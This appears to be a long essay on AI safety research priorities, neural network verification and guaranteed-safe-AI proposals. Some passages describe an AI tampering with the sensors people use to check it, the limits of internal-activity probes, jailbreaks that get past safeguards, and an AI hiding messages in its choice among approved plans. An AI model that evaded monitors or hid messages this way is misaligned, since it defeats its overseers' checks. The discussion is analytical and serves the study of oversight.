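ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for major language technology conferences, lists common reviewer objections that are often unjustified. These include complaints that a method is too simple, that a topic is too niche, or that the authors should have compared their results with a closed commercial model. The guidelines allow the last request only if it bears directly on the paper's claim. According to the guidelines, this request often rests on the assumption that researchers can ask scientific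 questions only of the "best" models. Authors can report reviewers who make such unjustified requests.

The organisers have evidently seen these objections often enough to warn against them, but the list does not show how common they are or whether authors change their plans to avoid them. Other evidence is weaker. *Position* (2026), which argues for small experiments designed around one idea, includes an imaginary reviewer who asks why the authors tested older models instead of GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) lists "limited experimental scale" among the recurring criticisms in reviews, but this could refer to the amount of data or the number of tests.

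*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models how research adapts to peer review, and acknowledges that the evidence is stronger for some parts of this process than for others. It reports that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting, about four per paper. These totals measure the reviewing workload, but not how authors adapt to what reviewers want.

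At least one funding programme describes its goals as "hard problems". Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million over five years to AI2050, which supports people working on a list of these problems. One of them is making AI safe and reliable, which could include work on narrow systems, so the label is little guide to which projects get money.

Employers' interests are easier to see. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists work that its alignment team would like other researchers to do. Nearly all of it concerns large language models or systems built from them, including ways to monitor a model's internal activity and to check whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer. Anthropic does not offer money for the work, but a young researcher who wants a job there could reasonably treat the list as a guide.

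### Studying the models people use

Researchers may study frontier models simply because companies deploy them. Anthropic begins its list by asking what research would help AI developers make their future systems safe, and a proof about an insulin pump would not help developers much with that. Results about weaker models can also mislead. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. A doctor might read that AI fails at diagnosis when the researchers had tested only a cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off.

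Researchers motivated by deployment would study whatever people use most, including cheap chatbots and the AI already in cars and medical equipment, while those motivated by prestige would choose the most capable model even if few people could use it. Many of the best-known models are also widely used, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart by looking at which chatbots appear in papers. Narrow systems would be a better test, because if researchers neglect a medical device that thousands of patients depend on, lack of deployment can't be the reason.

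### Wentworth's selection argument

Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are streetlighting and tries to explain how this happened. He imagines two new researchers, also called Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right.

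After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard and correctly sees that she has made no progress. She moves to AI governance. Bob has some simple but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on anything important. But funders can easily see Bob's results, and it is hard for anyone to measure whether they make humanity safer.

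This process can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 researchers work on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In each round of grants, 10 percent of those on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easy one produce results, and funders renew only the grants that produced results. After one round, five people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After two rounds, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 32. The field shifts because researchers without results leave, even if no one changes their mind about which problem matters more or responds to incentives as the scientists in the credit models do.

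Wentworth points out that the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. Selection would favour them either way, so the argument is a reason to distrust a field's priorities but doesn't show that they are wrong.

He sees a similar process inside AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a chief executive wants to win the race to build human-level AI but needs a safety strategy. One expert thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds views that could be stretched to justify racing. The executive adopts a version of those views that is even more favourable to racing. This is speculation about motives, although even a hostile review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, written about a year later, agreed that companies have a real incentive to think alignment is easy.

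Wentworth adds a psychological account of why newcomers choose easy problems in the first place, which selection does not explain. His third researcher, Carol, starts on the same problem as Alice. She realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check its behaviour. People could then miss failures and be unable to improve the system by trial and error. Carol briefly wonders how to solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to begin and switches to an easier problem. She may later say that she is solving a simplified version, or that her work will help near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest.

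Wentworth says that someone in Carol's position will always find another justification. This makes his account hard to test, because a researcher with good reasons to start on an easier problem would give many of the same explanations. His evidence comes mainly from talking to researchers. Others on LessWrong, the online forum where he published the essay, disagreed about whether people behave this way. One, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Another doubted that Carol would flinch, arguing that the community rewards people who describe new difficulties.

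Several junior researchers supported the part about funding. One said that needing to show progress on short grants had kept them producing papers for longer than they should have, and thought this pressure affected almost all junior researchers. Researchers with secure funding could spend more time learning before they had to publish.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames the current situation largely on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Figures from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, contradict this account of recruitment. Only about 20 percent of its participants in four recent rounds were undergraduates, and student groups were only its sixth-largest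 source of applicants in the latest round. However, these figures cover one programme and are not evidence against the selection argument.

### Replies to the streetlighting complaint

The hostile reviewer thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people correctly choosing tractable problems. If a hundred people would make no progress on the most important problem, they may do more good on the second most important. Wentworth could accept this in principle, but he thinks most of the easier work does nothing to help control AI much more capable than people.

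Leo Gao, another AI researcher, compared the complaint with earlier criticism of neural networks. Specialists in language and vision used to say that the networks only matched surface patterns and made no progress toward real understanding. Gao thinks the critics were partly right about the networks' weaknesses but wrong to conclude that the work was making no progress. Progress on a hard problem may not look like a direct attack on it. He also pointed out that most work in any field is poor, including most research on making AI more capable, but that a few good projects can still advance a field quickly.

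Wentworth replied that the most popular work in alignment is poor too. He judges work by whether it is general enough to remain useful once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. Gao answered that popularity had also been a bad guide in AI development. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed an influential paper on scaling laws when it appeared. These examples support Gao's view that good work can survive in a field where people judge work poorly. But both came from OpenAI, which could pay for them without academics' approval, while a young alignment researcher on a six-month grant can't fund unpopular work independently.

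The two came closer on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Wentworth thought the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if there were about ten times as much time left as he expected. Gao then listed four other approaches he considered promising, including the study of why networks behave well or badly in unfamiliar situations. Wentworth at first called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, but later made an exception for one group studying the theory of learning.

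Some critics questioned whether anyone knows which problems are the important hard ones. Theorists have published different lists, so most of the lists must be at least partly wrong. A researcher who refuses to give up could spend ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter. One commenter guessed that this had been as common a mistake in alignment as streetlighting. Another thought the field's biggest error had been waiting too long to experiment on real machine learning systems, because theorists had relied on rough analogies and unrealistic assumptions they could not check.

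A separate forum post defends incremental progress by pointing to ChatGPT. OpenAI adapted it from GPT-3, a larger version of GPT-2, which used an existing network design. Each step was fairly small. The post accepts that nobody is likely to stumble on a method for controlling superhuman AI this way before someone builds such an AI. But it argues that if the hard parts need ideas far beyond anyone's reach, researchers have to begin with the steps they can take. They don't know which steps will matter, so much of the work will be wasted.

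The comparison with ChatGPT leaves out an important advantage its developers had. At every stage, they could measure whether a new model predicted text better than the last one. In Carol's problem, an advanced AI could corrupt the measurements. Small steps work much better when researchers can tell which ones brought them closer to the goal, as Intel's engineers could with each new chip.

### Problems that decision-makers can see

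Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, distinguishes between legible and illegible safety problems. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can understand, so they are unlikely to allow an AI system to be released until someone appears to have solved it. They may allow one with an illegible problem to be released because they don't realise the problem exists. Researchers and funders are also more likely to overlook illegible problems, so fewer people work on them.

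Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm. Suppose a company will release a new AI once it has solved every problem its leaders can see. Solving those problems will take three years, while solving one they can't see will take five. If more researchers join the work on the visible problems and finish it in two years, the company releases the AI a year earlier, and the unseen problem is no closer to a solution. Dai therefore thinks researchers should work on illegible problems, above all by making them legible. He considers this almost as good as solving them, because leaders who understood the problems would wait.

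The argument depends on leaders delaying release until legible problems are solved. Anthropic acknowledges that language models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Company leaders understand this problem well and release the models anyway. They might be more cautious about a flaw that could cause a catastrophe, but if they would release the system regardless, solving a legible problem makes it safer without bringing the release forward.

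Dai also discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that solving a legible problem can be necessary for solving a less legible one, for example because researchers need experience with current models before they can supervise more capable ones. Dai would still ask whether an even less legible problem deserved the effort more.

Legible problems are not always easy to solve. Jailbreaks, for example, are easy to understand but remain unsolved after years of work. Dai's argument also does not count strongly against assurance of narrow systems. A proof about an insulin pump might lead to an earlier release of the pump, but Dai is worried about the early release of extremely capable general-purpose AI.

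### Easy questions about hard systems

The complaint about large models concerns which systems researchers choose to study, while Wentworth's is about which questions they ask. Both complaints can apply to the same project, because a researcher can ask an easy question about a hard system.

| Line of research | Question | System | Complaint it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing how frontier models behave | easy | hard | both |
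| Monitoring a model's internal activity for a known kind of bad behaviour | easy | hard | both |
| Eliciting latent knowledge from advanced AI | hard | hard | too much work on large models |
| Explaining every computation in a tiny network | hard | easy | neither |
| Proving properties of small collision-avoidance networks | easy | easy | streetlighting |

A question counts as easy here even if existing methods answer it unreliably. A behavioural test might find that a chatbot lied in three of 1,000 conversations, but it would not explain why, or show what the chatbot would do in situations the testers hadn't thought of. Anthropic describes its measurements of frontier models' alignment as focusing on "relatively surface-level properties", and wants outside researchers to develop deeper measurements. *AuditBench* (2026) makes some progress on this by evaluating auditing techniques on models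 with hidden behaviours. The auditor has to find a problem without knowing in advance what it is, which is much closer to what people would need from an audit of a dangerous system.

Monitoring is also limited in scope. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model is writing insecure code. Anthropic calls this a less ambitious alternative to understanding what the model is thinking. A probe may fail when the model's output differs from the probe's training examples, and it detects only what its makers thought to look for.

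Explaining every computation in a tiny network presents the opposite difficulty. The network may be small enough to print out, but there is no general method for turning its numbers into an explanation people can understand. Researchers have proved some results about small transformers, the type of network behind language models. This work should appeal to both sides because it tackles a hard question on a system small enough to study completely. Wentworth's relatively favourable view of interpretability suggests he might agree.

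The two incentives could easily work together. Prestige and jobs may influence which model a researcher studies, and a short grant may limit which questions the researcher has time to answer. Together, they would lead to quick tests of famous models. This would also explain why one critic sees too much ambition in the field while another sees too little. To check, someone could take a random sample of alignment papers and classify each by the difficulty of both its model and its question. Wentworth gives no such count, and Gringras and Salahshoor classified only the models.

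The complaints do conflict over two of the lines of research in the table. Critics of the focus on large models want more proofs about collision-avoidance networks, which Wentworth would probably regard as streetlighting. He wants capable people to work on eliciting latent knowledge from advanced AI, which those critics would probably consider premature. If someone builds such an AI soon, working up from small systems may take too long. The case for starting small also depends on whether the methods transfer to larger systems, and Wentworth's own test is a reasonable way to judge that. A method that works only on a network with a handful of inputs would fail, while one that researchers could extend to larger networks and more useful properties might pass.

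## Verifying neural networks, from aircraft controllers to transformers

Researchers have been proving properties of small collision-avoidance networks since 2017. The annual competition for verification tools now includes a network about 10,000 times as large as those. But many of the competition's problems still concern small changes to a single input, and work on verifying transformers has barely begun.

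### How a verifier bounds a network's output

In a common type of neural network, each unit, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step, called a ReLU, means each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

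Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 2x − 1). Its output is y = a − b, and the specification requires that y never exceed 0.6. A verifier could try three methods in turn:

1. It calculates a range for each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This is too weak, because it allows a to be 1 while b is 0. In fact a is 1 only when x is 1, and then b is 1 as well.
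2. It bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. Over this range, a is never above (x + 1)/2 and b is never below (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75, because the terms in x cancel. This is better but still not enough.
3. It splits the problem at x = 0.5, where b switches on. Below that point b is 0, so y equals a, which is at most 0.5. Above it, y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. The specification therefore holds.

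The first two methods are fast, and apart from rounding errors they never prove a false claim, but they often fail to prove true ones. Splitting settles every question eventually, though each split can double the work. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to get the tightest bound, splits only when that bound doesn't prove the claim, and processes thousands of the resulting cases at once on a graphics processor.

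### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

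The developers of ACAS Xu had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad advisory between the tested points. Earlier verification tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Katz and colleagues built their tool, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate numbers and temporarily lets them violate the ReLU's rule. It repeatedly corrects these violations, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of all the others. Reluplex answered each of eight simple test questions within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three of them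 within four hours.

The researchers then checked ten more realistic requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
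| "Strong right" if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | no answer | timed out |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The violation confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Another requirement, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft was distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. Here the requirement was at fault, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory and the researchers decided that this was acceptable.

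None of these requirements guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. Each concerns a single run of a network, whereas a collision depends on how the aircraft responds to a whole series of advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the full loop of advisories and responses, using a world model that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and another aircraft that only flies straight. They rounded the positions, speeds and angles to a grid, started from every near-collision and worked backwards to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance.

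They usually found a case in less than a minute, and when they replayed the cases on the original networks, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. In one, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the network ordered a turn that brought it back. Random simulation would rarely have found such cases. When the two aircraft started at different heights, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained an average of 0.07 near-collisions.

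Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. With the original networks, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

The ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype, and five years of work on them had produced much better verification tools. But most of that work did not address the main safety question, even though the system was narrow and had an obvious definition of failure. Researchers had concentrated on questions about a single network's output, which their tools could express and answer.

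### Larger networks in the annual competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each tool has a limited time to prove a property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

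| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | What the tools check |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | reworded versions of a sentence get the same classification |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | advisories suit the situation |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | an image keeps its label after tiny changes to its pixels |
| Collins RUL CNN | 60,000 to 262,000 | estimates of a part's remaining life respond sensibly to sensor readings |
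| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | an image keeps its label after tiny changes to its pixels |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | an image keeps its label after changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

Verification has also become faster. Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days or never finished, while the 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each. Faster hardware explains part of this, since most tools now run on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won the competition again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came a close second and gave no wrong answers. Its makers call it "vibe-coded", meaning they had AI write the code.

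The growth in size is less impressive than it looks. VGGNet-16, the largest network, has been a benchmark since 2022, so the maximum size has not grown in four years. Its easiest problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check than if all 150,528 input values could change.

In 2026, the property usually verified for image networks was still local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Some of these changes are tiny, such as a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre in one benchmark for indoor robots. Other benchmarks check limits on a power grid, the stability of a drone's controller, or whether a larger input always produces a larger output. A new format also lets specifications compare several networks, or several runs of the same one, and the organisers hope it will encourage more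 complex properties.

The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to chatbots. One of its two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools then check that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so another rewording with the same meaning could still fall outside the box.

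Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one 2026 benchmark, a network trained this way labelled 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would label 66.0 percent of them correctly even if every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

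Eight of the 13 verifiers also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN once. Rounding makes some answers hard to judge, and under earlier rules the organisers could in principle have accepted two contradictory answers as correct. They tightened the rules in 2026 and want each tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check, as the seL4 team did for its kernel.

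### Why transformers are harder

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage. In a ReLU network, the verifier only has to multiply uncertain values by fixed weights. In a transformer, it also has to multiply two uncertain values together in the attention step, which calculates how much each word should influence the others.

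Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Two simple upper bounds on their product are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. If q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1, the first bound gives 3, and the second gives −1. The first bound is better when q is less than k. Taking the smaller of the two is always at least as good as using either alone, but the result is no longer a plane, so carrying it through later layers takes a lot of computation.

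Liu and colleagues rewrote this choice between bounds as a ReLU, which let them use methods others had developed for older networks. In most of their 1,400 tests, this gave tighter bounds than the best earlier method. This is a clear but modest example of transfer. Their largest model was TinyBERT, a small language model that they trained to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the property was again local robustness.

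Methods that work well on small transformers may do badly on larger ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that takes a finding about attention on one input and tries to prove that it holds for all nearby inputs. It was tested on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Linear bounds of the kind α,β-CROWN uses had beaten simple ranges on small models, but they did worse on GPT-2's first layer. At one size of input change, linear bounds certified 0.2 percent of the claims, simple ranges 8.5 percent, and the new method 85.4 percent. In the second layer, with changes a fifth as large, the new method certified 47.9 percent of one type of claim. These results cover attention in the first two layers and do not establish what the whole model will write.

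Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that standard tools need a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds to fit on one graphics processor. Splitting both between two processors halved peak memory but forced them to use simple ranges in places. The resulting bounds were almost identical for a two-layer network, but off by up to about 6 for a four-layer one and almost 800 for a six-layer one. Splitting only the weights kept the bounds exact but cut peak memory by just 34 to 39 percent.

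### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Most verifiers use no insight into how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such insight reduces the computation needed for proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention step, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million, rather than robustness around one input.

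The researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates, and then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This structure reduces the number of cases. For example, the researchers proved that a model must be right on the input 10, 50, 30, 20 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 20, has 50 as its largest number and fills the other places using 50, 20 and just one of 10 or 30. A proof therefore has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four. To shorten the proof further, they replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out.

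| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92 percent |
| Consider combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2 percent |
| The same, without one method of tightening the bound | about 2 million | 34.9 percent |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger when the explanation matched the model more closely. Gross and colleagues concluded that understanding a model can shorten proofs about it, and that a proof can measure how good an explanation is.

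The computation needed for these proofs grows quickly with the size of the model. For the second proof, it grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which here is 64 numbers. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments would require almost 500 million times as much computation, even for a model with one attention step. For the least demanding proofs, computation grows with the square of the vocabulary size, but their guarantees are already much weaker.

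Gross and colleagues saw a more basic difficulty in the small errors that no explanation covers. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof without information about the signs has to allow for 100. In a deep network, such allowances can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. The researchers suggested estimating what typically happens instead of assuming the worst, which would give up the certainty of a proof. Paul Christiano and two colleagues had set out this approach in 2022.

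Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, considers the paper close to a negative result, because proofs of this kind would take too much computation for anything like a modern transformer. Gross and colleagues presented it as a prototype, left larger models to future work, and acknowledged that their proofs had not led to qualitatively new insights. Their figures support Dougherty's point about computation, at least for worst-case proofs, but also show that an explanation of a model small enough to understand can reduce the computation by a factor of several million.

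The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks formally, funded the project. Later work has treated compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. This use needs only small models, so it could continue even if the proofs never scale to large ones.

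### How aviation regulators are admitting machine learning

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI called for starting with lower-risk applications and using that experience to inform decisions about riskier ones. It also distinguished systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to assure. The roadmap does not itself set certification rules.

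The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work alongside them, and level 3 systems act with much more independence. EASA's 2024 guidance covered only the first two levels. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. A system with little authority can still be safety-critical, since bad advice to a pilot can cause an accident, but both agencies want evidence from modest uses before they allow more ambitious ones.

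The Collins RUL CNN benchmark in VNN-COMP fits this approach. Its networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. Airlines could first use the estimates to plan inspections, with mechanics still checking the parts, and later to inform pilots during flight. Ladner and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace supplied the benchmark to give verification researchers a realistic aviation problem.

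### Comparison with the history of software verification

Technically, this history resembles that of software. Researchers began with small networks, found where their tools were slow or wrong, and extended the tools to larger networks and new types of layer. Some of what they learned about ReLUs has helped with transformers.

Commercial use of neural network verifiers has hardly begun, and they have had few users like the Airbus engineers and Facebook programmers whose needs shaped Astrée and Infer. The verifiers' developers mostly compete on benchmarks that researchers propose, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of those in the 2026 competition. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half the participants vote for it, and they have little reason to vote for one that none of their tools can handle.

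It may be too early to expect heavy use of neural network verification. Infer took about ten years to go from its first papers to heavy use at Facebook, and Reluplex is nine years old. But Infer's developers could test it on programs that people already used, while the best-studied networks in this field came from a prototype. If an airline relied on a verified network to schedule inspections, it would soon discover which properties the benchmarks had left out.

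## Attempts at guarantees for general-purpose AI

Verifiers can still prove very little about even a small language model. Some researchers who want guarantees for the most powerful AI therefore propose checking the AI's actions before they take effect, rather than verifying the network itself. They began with general-purpose AI, although engineers could already have verified many narrower systems.

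In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that the only sure way to control human-level AI is to build it so that it provably meets requirements people have set. They wrote that even an AI nobody understands could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalized the idea and called it guaranteed safe AI. They thought testing would never be enough. OpenAI, for example, evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

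### Specification, world model and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues rank many methods of building each component by how much safety the method would provide.

| Component | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | a precise statement of which effects are acceptable | rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | formal rules that people have written or audited |
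| World model | the possible effects of each thing the AI might do | an opaque simulator trained on data | a model that experts have audited in full |
| Verifier | evidence that the AI's output meets the specification, according to the world model | a set of tests | a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure |

Suppose a power company lets an AI decide how to charge a large battery. The specification is that the battery must never get hotter than 60 degrees. According to the world model, each minute of charging heats the battery by 0.5 to 2 degrees, and it gets no hotter once charging stops. The battery is at 35 degrees, and the AI proposes to charge it for 10 minutes. At worst it would reach 35 + 10 × 2 = 55 degrees, so the verifier allows the plan. A 15-minute charge could reach 65 degrees, so the verifier rejects it, even though the battery would reach only 50 degrees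 if it heated at one degree a minute.

Like the guard on a chatbot's payments, the verifier works however large or opaque the AI is. The world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model contain a range of things someone might do, rather than a prediction of what they will do, and the verifier would check them all. But the wider the range, the more often the verifier rejects plans that are harmless.

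If a damaged battery heats by three degrees a minute, it will reach 65 degrees by the end of the 10-minute charge, even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong. After one minute the battery would be at 38 degrees, but the model allows at most 37 by then, so a simple backup controller could stop the charge.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, has described how a backup can also make verification easier. The verifier only has to check that one more minute under the AI's control would leave the battery in a state the backup can keep safe. The AI could then start the 15-minute charge and continue as long as the temperature stayed at or below 58 degrees.

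An approved plan could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 plans would all pass, the AI can convey 10 bits by choosing one of them, since 2^10 = 1,024. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that no other plan is acceptable. The AI could then convey only one bit, by giving the plan or declining to. Many practical problems allow more than one good plan, and for those she would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

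### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Laboratories use DNA synthesis machines to make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds interpreted Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing that these machines should prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. He thought this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He said biologists had recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they had no real idea what it was doing.

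Andrew Dickson, another critic, argued that such a proof would require predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people, and that the only way to do this is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of it to start from. Researchers at Google had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

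Dickson objects more broadly that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software.

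Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had always meant for a biosafety board, rather than a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper program between the AI and the synthesis machine would refuse all others. The gatekeeper would not need a theory of disease, because it would only check whether a sequence is on the list.

This answers the objection for a machine with a fixed list, although the list would have drawbacks. Scientists often want DNA that nobody has made before, so the board would have to consider each new request. Someone might also order several permitted fragments and join them into a forbidden sequence.

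But Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, had proposed more than a list of permitted sequences. Their example of an easy early project was a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The same paper also proposed a "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Both proposals are about making DNA safely, but the second is harder. The agent's world model would have to relate the structure of molecules to disease. Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections apply to this agent, and such a list doesn't answer them.

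Ammann defended a version of the hard question, arguing that one could guarantee a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. It would be enough to model, for each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, whether the two together could let the virus in. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, that would mean 30,000 small simulations. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, just as the battery's verifier rejects some harmless charges.

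Ammann's plan is far more manageable than simulating a body, but she accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. To support a guarantee, the simulations would have to identify every pair of proteins that lets a virus into a cell, which is much harder than being right most of the time. The test also covers only viruses that infect people, so a sequence for a virus that destroys crops could pass.

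Dickson added that, even for the fixed list, a customer who receives a valid proof about a machine cannot easily confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defects or secret changes. Ammann answered that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system, but she agreed that people would also need to trust the hardware.

### Narrow uses and general claims

Ammann does not expect guaranteed safe AI to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She thinks the approach suits well-understood areas that stay predictable despite small disturbances, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Each application would be narrow, but engineers could use the same method to build many of them.

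Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper and had been offered co-authorship, was not satisfied. He complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but to the urgent need for guarantees on advanced AI when explaining why it matters. He admitted that different people often make the two arguments. He called the approach vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration.

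His complaint is fair. A verified grid controller would not make a general-purpose AI safe for everything else people want from it. The controller would still be useful, and securing a grid would limit the damage a hostile AI could do.

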